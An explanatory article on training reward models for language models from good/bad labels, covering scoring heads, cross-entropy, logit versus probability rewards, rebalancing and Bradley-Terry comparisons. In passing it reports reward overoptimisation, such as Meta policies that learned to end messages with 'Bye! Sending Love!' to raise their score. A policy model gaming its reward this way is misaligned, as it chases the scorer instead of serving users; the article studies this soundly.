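# Training reward models for language models from good and bad labels, and what validation accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC show

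## What is a reward model, and what are good and bad labels?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt (the question, instruction or conversation to which the language model responds) and one answer, and returns a single number, the reward. A higher number should mean a better answer. Developers use rewards to train a language model or to choose among several of its answers. In both cases, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here are answers.

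For many of the tasks people give a language model, nobody can write down a formula for quality. A short program can check a sum, but not whether a summary is fair or a letter tactful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, addressed tasks of this kind. People judged a sample of answers, the researchers fitted a reward model to the judgments, and the reward model then scored answers in their place. This was necessary because of the number of answers involved. A training run went through two million, while the summarisation models used 60,000 human judgments.

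Such judgments come in two main forms. A good/bad label marks a single answer, judged on its own, as 1 (good) or 0 (bad). A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt someone preferred. The simplest way to train a reward model on good/bad labels is to fine-tune a language model (continue its training on a smaller, specific set of data) as a classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be labeled 1, and to use its score as the reward.

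Developers keep some labelled answers out of training to test whether the classifier has learned anything general. This held-out set is called a validation set when developers use it to choose settings, and a test set when they use it once, at the end. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) split its data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the validation or test set. Otherwise, a customer who sent nearly the same prompt fifty times would appear on both sides of the split, and the classifier could score well by remembering that customer's prompts. For the same reason, when a prompt has several labelled answers, they should all go on the same side.

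### What developers do with the reward

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Then the cycle starts again with fresh answers. Left to itself this process moves the policy towards whatever text scores highest, sensible or not, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy trains on

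$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\rho$ the model from which it started, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a given answer, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied and its text coherent. It also keeps the policy near the kind of answer from which the reward model learned, since on very different text the scores have no labels behind them. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token (the word fragments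 in which a language model writes), and gave as their reason the danger of overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising after true quality has stopped.

In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is easy to set up and does not change the policy's weights. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this with 100 solutions per problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. "Verifier" is the usual word for a reward model whose labels record correctness. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. A single answer from their policy was correct 51.9% of the time, and the answer that a small verifier ranked highest out of 32 was correct 60.8% of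 the time. The most frequent final answer among 32 was correct 66.6% of the time, and finding it requires no reward model or labels.

Rejection sampling, in the strict sense, draws answers until one scores above a set threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a similar method with a fixed budget, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each of N candidates and the system submits a random accepted one, or abstains if there are none. A threshold depends on how high the scores are, whereas best-of-N depends only on their order and always returns an answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, but language-model developers mostly use it for a training method. They draw several answers to each prompt, keep the ones that score highest, and fine-tune the policy on those. They can keep the highest-scoring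 answers for each prompt or in the whole pool, and the two choices can give different results. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five in the pool include two answers to one prompt and none to another.

### Where the labels come from, and what a 0 means

A label of 0 can mean different things about an answer depending on who or what assigned it, even though all the 0s look the same in the data file.

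Annotators are people who are paid to read answers and judge them by written guidelines. A 0 from an annotator means that somebody read the answer and judged it bad, though that judgment depends on where the researchers draw the line. *RLBFF* (2025) derived yes/no labels for helpfulness from the ratings of three annotators. An answer got a "yes" if all three had found it perfectly or mostly helpful, and a "no" if they had found it slightly helpful or not helpful. Some questions are also hard to answer with a yes or no. The roughly 40 contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues marked single answers for such things as made-up facts and harmful advice. These marks were used for evaluation, while the reward model was trained on rankings. The researchers dropped an item on whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the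 text. Even careful annotators sometimes disagree. When the same contractors compared answers, any two of them agreed about 73% of the time, and there is little reason to expect marks on single answers to be much less noisy.

Chatbot users supply free labels when they react to some answers and not to others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. An answer with a heart got a 1 and an answer without one got a 0. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the 0 label covers wrong answers, dull answers, correct answers to routine questions, and excellent answers that users didn't react to. The paper is inconsistent about this, since it defines 0 as negative feedback but assigns it to any answer without a heart. Hearts are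 also concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart.

A thumbs-down is a different sort of 0 than silence, because the user chose to object. Han and colleagues measured how several signals from a new user's first day correlated with whether that user was still active in the second week. Ten percentage points more hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, ten points more thumbs-up with 5% higher odds, and ten points more thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, adjusted for a few other factors such as the number of first-day prompts, but they make it plausible that a thumbs-down carries information that silence lacks. Labels can also come from what users write next. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users'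 replies into four ordered levels rather than two, and ranks replies that correct an error below those that show positive engagement.

For mathematics and programming, a computer can assign the labels by checking the result. Cobbe and colleagues marked a solution 1 if it reached the right final number and 0 if it did not, so solutions that reached the right number by faulty reasoning were still labelled good. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that checkers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid answers, so a correct solution in an unexpected form can get a 0, and that tests for computer code can miss rare cases, so a faulty program can get a 1. A solution that gets a 0 has failed the check and is usually wrong, so a 0 is much stronger evidence of a bad answer than a missing heart is.

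The last common source is another language model. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a survey, gives as examples the RLAIF dataset, which was labelled by Google's PaLM 2 instead of people, and UltraFeedback, which relied on GPT-4. Both consist of preferences between answers, but developers can also ask a model for a yes or no on a single answer. A 0 then means that the judging model returned "no". If that model is biased against short answers, a reward model that fits its labels well will be too, and a held-out set labelled by the same judging model will not reveal the bias.

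### A short history

Researchers used good/bad classifiers as rewards before chatbots made reward models well known. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, then used its log odds (the raw score before conversion into a probability) as the reward for a policy that continued passages from books. This was a preliminary test with a simulated judge. In the main experiments they asked people to pick the best of four continuations, because they had found early on that people could not give consistent absolute scores. People preferred the continuations of a policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to those of the classifier-trained policy 77% of the time. This suggests that a good classifier may be a poor reward on text unlike its training data. It is not evidence against binary labels in general, because the classifier was trained on shop reviews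 and had to score fiction.

Two years later Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a verifier on binary labels. They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, had a language model write 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and labelled each of the roughly 750,000 solutions correct or incorrect by its final answer. When the verifier chose among 100 solutions, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion that answered once. The verifier did not help when the training set was small. Later work, such as *V-STaR* (2024), calls these verifiers outcome-supervised reward models, a name that Lambert traces to a 2022 paper.

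Reward models for general-purpose assistants were instead trained on comparisons between answers. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written, had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, trained a reward model on all the resulting pairs, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Pairwise reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. They are still the most common kind according to Lambert, who describes outcome reward models as a niche.

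Classifiers of single answers are still used where labels arrive one at a time. Meta used its Love classifier in the same training run as two pairwise reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Writers often call such classifiers "pointwise", but you can't tell from how a reward model scores an answer what sort of labels it learned from, or how training used them. The pointwise reward model in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on conversational models in production, scores one answer at a time but learned from pairs. Montgomery and colleagues started with single labels instead, using a program to mark each solution as correct or incorrect, and then trained their verifier to score every correct solution above every incorrect one.

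### Three questions to keep apart

Measures such as accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC on held-out answers show how well the classifier predicts the labels. A good result shows only that it can predict what the labels record, so even perfect predictions of which answers received hearts would not show whether those answers were true.

A reward model can label most answers correctly and still fail to rank answers to the same prompt. Suppose nine of ten answers to an easy prompt are good, but only one of ten answers to a hard prompt is. A classifier that gives every answer to the easy prompt the same high score and every answer to the hard prompt the same low score gets 18 of the 20 labels right. It is no help in best-of-N selection, because it doesn't distinguish between answers to the same prompt. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore reports both how often a correct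 answer outscores an incorrect one and the share of problems for which the top-scoring answer is correct.

A reward model that does well on held-out answers may still become unreliable when its score is optimised. Held-out answers normally come from the same source as the training answers, whereas reinforcement learning and large-scale sampling select for answers with unusually high scores, including some that score high by mistake. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. At Meta, policies trained too hard on the Love score began ending their messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

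## How does a classifier of answers become a reward?

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a reward model by replacing its last layer, training it on labelled answers, and choosing which form of its output to use as the reward. The first two steps are the same for any text classifier. The choice of output can change what a policy learns to write, even with the same classifier.

### The scoring head

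A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens and computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each one. Its output layer converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is as the next one. In a reward model, a scoring head takes the place of that layer and converts the hidden state into a single number:

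$$z = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is one more weight, and $z$ is the logit, the classifier's raw score. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has only 4,097 weights. The head usually takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer as its input. In most current language models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and answer.

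In TRL, an open-source library for training language models, developers get such a head by loading a sequence-classification model with the number of labels set to 1. If they use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, they must also list the head among the parts to train and save, according to a copy of the library's documentation hosted by Mintlify. Otherwise the head would keep its random starting weights, and the scores would be meaningless.

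Some reward models depart from this design. Montgomery and colleagues used a head with two layers. Lambert describes outcome reward models that make a prediction at every token of the answer. Training compares each prediction with the answer's one label, and the developer then combines the predictions into a single score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, kept the original output layer. Their reward model reads the log of a software agent's attempt to fix a problem in a program, and they trained it to output YES if the attempt succeeded and NO if it failed. With $l_y$ and $l_n$ for the log probabilities of the two words, the score is

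$$\frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y}+e^{l_n}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(l_y-l_n)}}$$

The right-hand side is the sigmoid of $l_y - l_n$, so this model also has a logit, the difference between the two log probabilities.

### Training with binary cross-entropy

The sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns the logit into a probability that the answer is good. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and large positive and negative logits give probabilities close to 1 and 0. For an answer with label $y$ (1 for good, 0 for bad), the binary cross-entropy loss is

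$$\ell = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

The label makes one of the two terms zero, so the loss is $-\ln p$ for a good answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a bad one. In both cases, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label.

Training needs to know how the loss changes when the logit changes. The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/(p(1-p))$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplied together, they leave

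$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. It is close to 0 when the prediction is nearly right, and its absolute value never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction is.

Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, with $w = (0.5, 0.2)$, $b = 0.4$ and a label of 0. The logit is 1.2, the probability is 0.769 and the loss is 1.46. The gradient of the loss is 0.769 with respect to both the logit and $b$. For each weight in $w$, it is 0.769 times the matching number in $h$. With a step size of 0.1, the update changes $w$ to (0.346, 0.277) and $b$ to 0.323. The same answer now gets a logit of 0.74, a probability of 0.677 and a loss of 1.13. If the label had been 1, the gradient with respect to the logit would have been −0.231, and the same step size would have raised the logit to 1.34. In real training, the gradient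 also flows back through the head into the rest of the language model, and each update averages over a batch of answers.

The loss also determines what the probability means. If the classifier cannot tell ten answers apart and seven of them are good, their gradients add up to $10p - 7$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$. Training therefore pushes the probability towards the frequency of good labels among similar answers, and the logit towards the log odds of a good label, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

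### Logit, probability or 0/1

Developights can use as the reward the classifier's logit, its probability, or a score that is 1 if the probability passes a threshold such as 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The sigmoid flattens at both ends, an effect called saturation. Logits of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, which differ by less than 0.02. If the aim is to get as many good answers as possible, the probability is the more sensible reward, since an answer with a 98.2% chance of being good is nearly as valuable as one with a 99.97% chance. A logit reward increases by the same amount when an answer moves from 4 to 8 as when it moves from −2 to 2, although the second change raises the chance of a good answer from 12% to 88%. However, the logit preserves distinctions among answers that are all very likely to be good. Some of them may be better than others in ways that a binary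 label cannot record, though the loss does not guarantee that the logit will order them correctly.

Best-of-N picks the same answer whether it ranks by logit or by probability, because the sigmoid always increases. A 0/1 reward does worse because it leaves ties, and the system has to choose at random among all the answers that pass. Rounding can also create ties between probabilities. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so answers with logits of 7 and 12 tie unless they are ranked by logit.

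The choice between logits and probabilities does matter when a system adds scores up. In weighted majority voting, the system groups solutions by their final answer, sums the scores in each group and returns the answer with the largest total. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) does this with a small verifier that has a sigmoid on its head and is trained with binary cross-entropy. Suppose three solutions end in "12" and have a logit of 1 each, while one solution ends in "15" and has a logit of 4. Summing the logits selects 15, by 4 to 3, but summing the probabilities selects 12, by 2.19 to 0.98. A solution with a negative logit also lowers its own answer's total when logits are summed, whereas every extra solution raises the total when probabilities are summed.

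In reinforcement learning the size of the reward matters too. The simplest policy update is

$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the policy's weights that makes answer $y$ more probable, and the reward $r$ sets how far to go in that direction. The policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so a push that is equally strong for every answer cancels out on average. Only differences in reward change the policy in the long run. A logit reward therefore keeps a strong incentive to move from 4 to 8, while a probability reward has almost none left at that point.

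Shum and colleagues give a mathematical argument for using the probability as the reward. They conclude that if the reward model is calibrated, so that 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are good, the expected update is the same as it would be with the true labels. This follows if each score equals the chance that the particular answer is good, but calibration is a much weaker condition. A reward model that gave every answer the policy's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the expected update would be zero because equal scores don't separate good answers from bad ones.

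Many reinforcement-learning methods reduce noise by drawing several answers to the same prompt and subtracting their average reward from each one's reward. The difference is called the advantage. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. The table shows this calculation for four answers to one prompt, with a threshold of 0.5 for the 0/1 reward.

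| Logit | Advantage with logit | Probability | Advantage with probability | 0/1 reward | Advantage with 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +5 | 0.9997 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.982 | +0.24 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.881 | +0.14 | 1 | +0.25 |
| −2 | −5 | 0.119 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.75 |

The third answer has an 88% chance of being good. A policy trained on the probability learns to write more answers like it, while one trained on the logit learns to write fewer, because the first answer raises the average logit to 3 and the third answer's logit is only about 2. The 0/1 reward is the same for the first three answers. If all four had passed the threshold, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

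Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method of this kind, normally also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which can undo the effect of saturation. With logits of 8, 7, 5 and 4, all four probabilities lie between 0.982 and 0.9997, and the raw advantages are at most about 0.01 in size. After the division, the answer with a logit of 4 has an advantage of −1.62. The worst answer in the table would get −1.72. The policy is then pushed away from an answer with a probability of 98.2% almost as hard as from one with a probability of 12%. A probability reward therefore doesn't prevent overreaction to tiny differences if the algorithm rescales them.

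A classifier can also give a 0/1 reward by sampling from its probabilities instead of applying a fixed threshold. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) does this with a verifier, a language model instructed to output only 0 or 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6, the sampled reward is 1 about six times in ten and averages 0.6 over many draws, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would make it 1 every time. The paper also defines a soft reward, which is the model's probability for "1" if it outputs "1", and one minus its probability for "0" if it outputs "0". When the model puts almost all its probability on those two outputs, both formulas give nearly the same number, so the soft reward is close to the average of the sampled reward, with most of the sampling noise removed.

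The fixed range of the probability is useful when developers combine a classifier with other rewards. In Shum and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, an attempt that passed the software tests earned 1 plus the classifier's score, a finished attempt that failed them earned the score alone, and an unfinished attempt earned the score minus 0.5. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, it can affect the ranking among passing attempts or among failed ones, but it can never lift a failed attempt above one that passed. A logit has no fixed range, so a failed attempt with a logit of 8 could earn more than one that passed. The policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on the test results alone.

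### What rebalancing does to the score

When good labels are rare, developers often change the mix of the training data. Han and colleagues raised the share of answers with a heart from about 0.1% to 10% in a training set of one million. Such a change shifts every score, by an amount that Bayes' theorem gives exactly. The log odds that an answer $x$ is good are

$$\ln\frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid 1)}{P(x \mid 0)} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

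where $\pi$ is now the prevalence, the share of good answers in the data. The first term on the right compares how common such an answer is among good answers and among bad ones. If developers copy or drop examples at random within each class, this term stays the same and only the second one changes. At a prevalence of 0.1% there are 999 bad answers for each good one, and at 10% there are 9. The odds rise by a factor of 999/9 = 111, so the logit rises by $\ln 111 \approx 4.71$, whatever the answer.

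A classifier trained on the rebalanced data overstates the chance of a good label in the original population. Subtracting 4.71 from its logits corrects this. A predicted 50%, which is a logit of 0, then becomes about 0.9%, a predicted 90% becomes about 7.5%, and a predicted 99% becomes about 47%.

This result is well known for logistic regression, which has the same form as a scoring head on a fixed hidden state. *Stagewise Boosting Distributional Regression* (2024) uses a 2001 proof by King and Zeng to show that the correction only adds a constant to the linear predictor and does not change the other coefficients. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) notes that adjusting the constant is equivalent to adjusting the threshold. To accept only answers with a better than even chance of being good in the original population, a developer can subtract 4.71 from every logit or require an uncorrected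 predicted probability above 99.1%. For a fine-tuned language model the result is approximate, because the mix of the data also affects what the rest of the network learns.

Whether the constant matters depends on how the system uses the score:

- In best-of-N it cancels, because every candidate gains the same amount and the order stays the same.
- With a logit reward it also cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average of the group. Without that subtraction it still has no effect on the expected update, but it can add noise.
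- With a probability reward it does not cancel, because the shift comes before the sigmoid. Two answers with corrected logits of −4.71 and −2.71 have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.062. After rebalancing the logits are 0 and 2 and the probabilities 0.5 and 0.88, so the difference in reward is about seven times as large.
- With a fixed threshold it does not cancel either, and many more answers pass.
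- In weighted voting with logits, an answer that appears in five solutions gains five times the constant, while an answer that appears in one gains it once. Rebalancing then shifts the result towards common answers.

The constant can also vary within the data. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* derives a separate shift for each group when the sampling rates differ between groups. If a developer rebalances mathematics prompts and chat prompts separately, the two kinds of prompt get different shifts. This doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which share a shift, but it distorts comparisons between the two kinds of prompt. If the sampling depends on a property of the answer, such as which model wrote it, the shift can differ between two answers to the same prompt, and then even best-of-N can choose a different answer.

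Shum and colleagues' experiments show a partly similar pattern. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8, which in theory lowers every logit by 2.77. On attempts by one of their two policies, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.080 to 0.349. ROC-AUC, the chance that a random good answer outscores a random bad one, fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. The ratio affected the level of the scores much more than their order, but a constant shift doesn't explain all the results. This policy solved about 52% of the problems on a single attempt, so a 1:1 ratio should have produced the best calibration, but its error was 0.132, higher than at 2:1. The error was also lower at 1:4 than at 1:2. Developers who need accurate probabilities should therefore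 check them on held-out data with the original prevalence instead of relying on the formula alone.

Binary cross-entropy ties the constant in the reward to the share of good answers in the training data. Pairwise training does not determine this constant, because adding the same number to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. A logit of 0 from a pairwise-trained model therefore has no fixed meaning as a probability. The TRL documentation suggests adding a small loss term to keep the average reward near zero.

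### Two verifiers from 2025

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained a verifier with one label per answer and binary cross-entropy. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, medicine and physics. Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 reasoned answers to each of 5,750 questions, for a total of 84,098. An answer got a 1 if its final choice was correct and a 0 if not. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on these labels with LoRA, using a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0001, for one epoch (one pass over the data), or about 5,300 updates.

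They tested the verifier on 2,063 other questions. The same Llama model answered 50.3% of them correctly on a single try. Best-of-N with the verifier reached 57.3% with two answers, 61.5% with four and 65.4% with 16, while a majority vote among 16 answers reached 57.2%. At least one of the 16 answers was correct for 86.1% of the questions, so the verifier achieved about 42% of the possible gain over a single try. A generative verifier, which writes a critique before giving its verdict, reached 70.0%, but took about 0.057 seconds per answer instead of 0.0005.

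A classifier trained on final results might learn to recognise correct final answers and ignore the reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested for this on mathematics problems, using solutions that contained a mistake but still reached the correct answer. They replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The verifiers performed considerably worse, so their scores did depend on the reasoning. This kind of verifier did worst on mathematics, where a version with 1.5 billion parameters chose worse answers than a majority vote.

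Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier on pairs of solutions. It also has 1.5 billion parameters and also lost to the majority vote on competition mathematics. The researchers started from 32,000 mathematics problems and collected one solution to each from ten language models. They discarded every problem whose ten solutions were all correct or all incorrect, since a pair needs one of each. With binary cross-entropy, such problems would still contribute to training, if only by showing which problems are hard. They trained the verifier on the remaining 11,420 problems for one epoch, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005.

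The scores were more useful when combined with voting. On AIME 2025, weighting the majority vote among 32 solutions by the verifier's scores raised accuracy from 66.6% to 68.8%. Another method, which averages the scores for each final answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it, reached 69.1%. Scoring all 32 solutions took 1.66 seconds on one GPU, while generating them took almost 24 minutes. The verifier received only the final write-up of each solution. When Montgomery and colleagues trained and tested a version that also received the long reasoning preceding the write-up, accuracy fell with every selection method they tried.

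## Do good and bad labels teach as much as comparisons?

A good/bad classifier and a reward model trained on comparisons can use the same network, with a scoring head that outputs one number. They differ in their labels and loss. The two methods are closely related mathematically, and neither is consistently better in the few experiments that compare them directly.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a hidden positive strength. In Lambert's account, people's choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. The probability that somebody prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the strength of answer 1 divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as $e^r$, so that $r$ can be any number, this becomes

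$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A reward model supplies the values of $r$, and training minimises the negative log of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice:

$$\ell = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here $r_w$ is the reward of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Each update raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the other one's, and the gradient for each reward has size $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. With rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37 and the gradient size is 0.31. Once the preferred answer's reward is 4 higher than the other's, the gradient size is only 0.02.

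### The classifier's logits already predict comparisons

A classifier trained on good/bad labels never sees a comparison, but its logits imply one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two answers are good, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the corresponding logits. Assume that the labels are independent given the answers, meaning that once both answers are known, the label on one carries no further information about the label on the other. The first answer is then good and the second bad with probability $p_1(1-p_2)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p_2(1-p_1)$. If exactly one of them is good, the chance that it is the first is

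$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ leaves only the odds $p/(1-p)$, which equal $e^z$:

$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}} = \sigma(z_1 - z_2)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of rewards. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the chance that the first is the good one is 0.36/0.42, or 86%. Their logits are 2.20 and 0.41, and the sigmoid of the difference is also 0.86.

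The result still holds in one common case where the two labels are not independent. A strict annotator may lower the logits of both answers by the same amount, which makes their labels correlated, but this shift cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. It does not cancel for a classifier trained on single labels from many annotators, because the classifier averages over strict and lenient people, which makes the differences between its logits somewhat too small.

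The formula applies only when exactly one of the two answers is good, which happens 42% of the time in the example. The other 58% of the time, both answers get the same label, so the labels don't show which is better. An annotator who compares the two can still choose.

### What each kind of label adds

A classifier trained on single answers can lower its loss just by recognising the prompt, but a reward model trained on comparisons normally can't, because both answers respond to the same prompt. With the easy and the hard prompt described earlier, where 90% and 10% of the answers are good, always predicting 0.5 gives the classifier an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Predicting 0.9 for every answer to the easy prompt and 0.1 for every answer to the hard one lowers the loss to 0.33. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers in a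 pair, so the loss stays at 0.69. The classifier may well also learn the differences between answers to the same prompt, but its low loss is not evidence that it has. Recognising the prompt also raises ROC-AUC computed over all prompts together, but not ROC-AUC computed within each prompt.

Han and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit assignment. When a user reacts at the end of a long conversation, the cause may be the last answer, an earlier answer or something in the user's own messages, and the label doesn't show which. When someone compares two answers to the same conversation, only the answers can explain the preference.

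Comparisons can also be easier to make. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. A good/bad label requires less precision than a numerical score, but the rater still has to decide where "good" begins.

The main practical advantage of good and bad labels is that they don't require a second answer to the same prompt. A chatbot user usually sees only one answer and may react to it. These labels also rate how good an answer is on its own, while comparisons within a prompt only show which answer is better. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt therefore doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. A network trained on comparisons may still produce sensible absolute scores, since it scores all prompts with the same weights, but the loss doesn't require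 it to.

This matters when a system needs a threshold for accepting answers. If all four candidates for a prompt are wrong, a Bradley-Terry model still ranks one of them first, and that answer's score doesn't show that it is unusable. A calibrated classifier might give each candidate a 5% chance of being good, and the system could then abstain or draw more answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly objects that Bradley-Terry scores leave developers without a trustworthy threshold.

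### An experiment with paired and unpaired labels

Before relying on hearts from separate conversations, Han and colleagues tested whether unpaired labels could teach a reward model to rank answers at all. They used Anthropic's Helpful dataset, which consists of pairs of answers with one accepted and one rejected, and trained three reward models:

- on pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss;
- on pairs, with binary cross-entropy, so that both answers were in the same batch but the loss treated each one separately;
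- on unpaired answers, with binary cross-entropy.

To make the unpaired data, they kept one answer from each pair at random and labeled it 1 if it was accepted or 0 if it was rejected. They then measured how often each model scored the accepted answer higher in the test pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate. The preference accuracy of the model trained on unpaired labels was only 3% lower, and the gap narrowed with more training samples, becoming marginal above 100,000. Han and colleagues give no figure for the second model in their discussion, so it is hard to say how much of the 3% comes from the loss function and how much from removing one answer from every pair. Removing those answers also halves the number available for training.

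The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from real users. Han and colleagues call the data a toy dataset. Every label came from someone who had deliberately compared two answers, whereas most of the 0s in Meta's production data came from users who had not reacted. The way the researchers built the dataset also removed most of the credit-assignment problem. They chose at random which answer to keep, so every prompt was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, and a classifier could gain nothing on average by judging the prompt. Hearts are much more common in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a classifier trained on them can gain a good deal by judging the prompt.

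The artificial labels were worse than ordinary good/bad labels in one respect. A rejected answer may have been adequate but lost to an excellent one, and an accepted answer may have been poor but better than the alternative. The classifier therefore learned to estimate how likely an answer was to win a comparison, rather than how likely it was to be good.

### Does a reward need more than the right order?

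Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need Bradley-Terry probabilities. They contrast reward modelling with a chatbot ranking in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model appeared in over 26,000 on average, which is enough to estimate its strength directly. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in just one comparison, so the reward model has to predict strengths from features of the text, including for answers that nobody has compared.

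Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns reward differences that approach the true ones as the data grow, under assumptions about the smoothness of the true reward and the range of the comparisons. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends on an assumption about human error, namely that each annotator adds a personal bias to an answer's true value and the difference between two such biases has a logistic distribution. If that difference has a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which gives different probabilities for the same rewards but the same true order of answers.

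Their alternative criterion is order consistency, which requires the reward model to give the higher score to whichever of two answers has the higher true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning, where the distances between rewards also matter.

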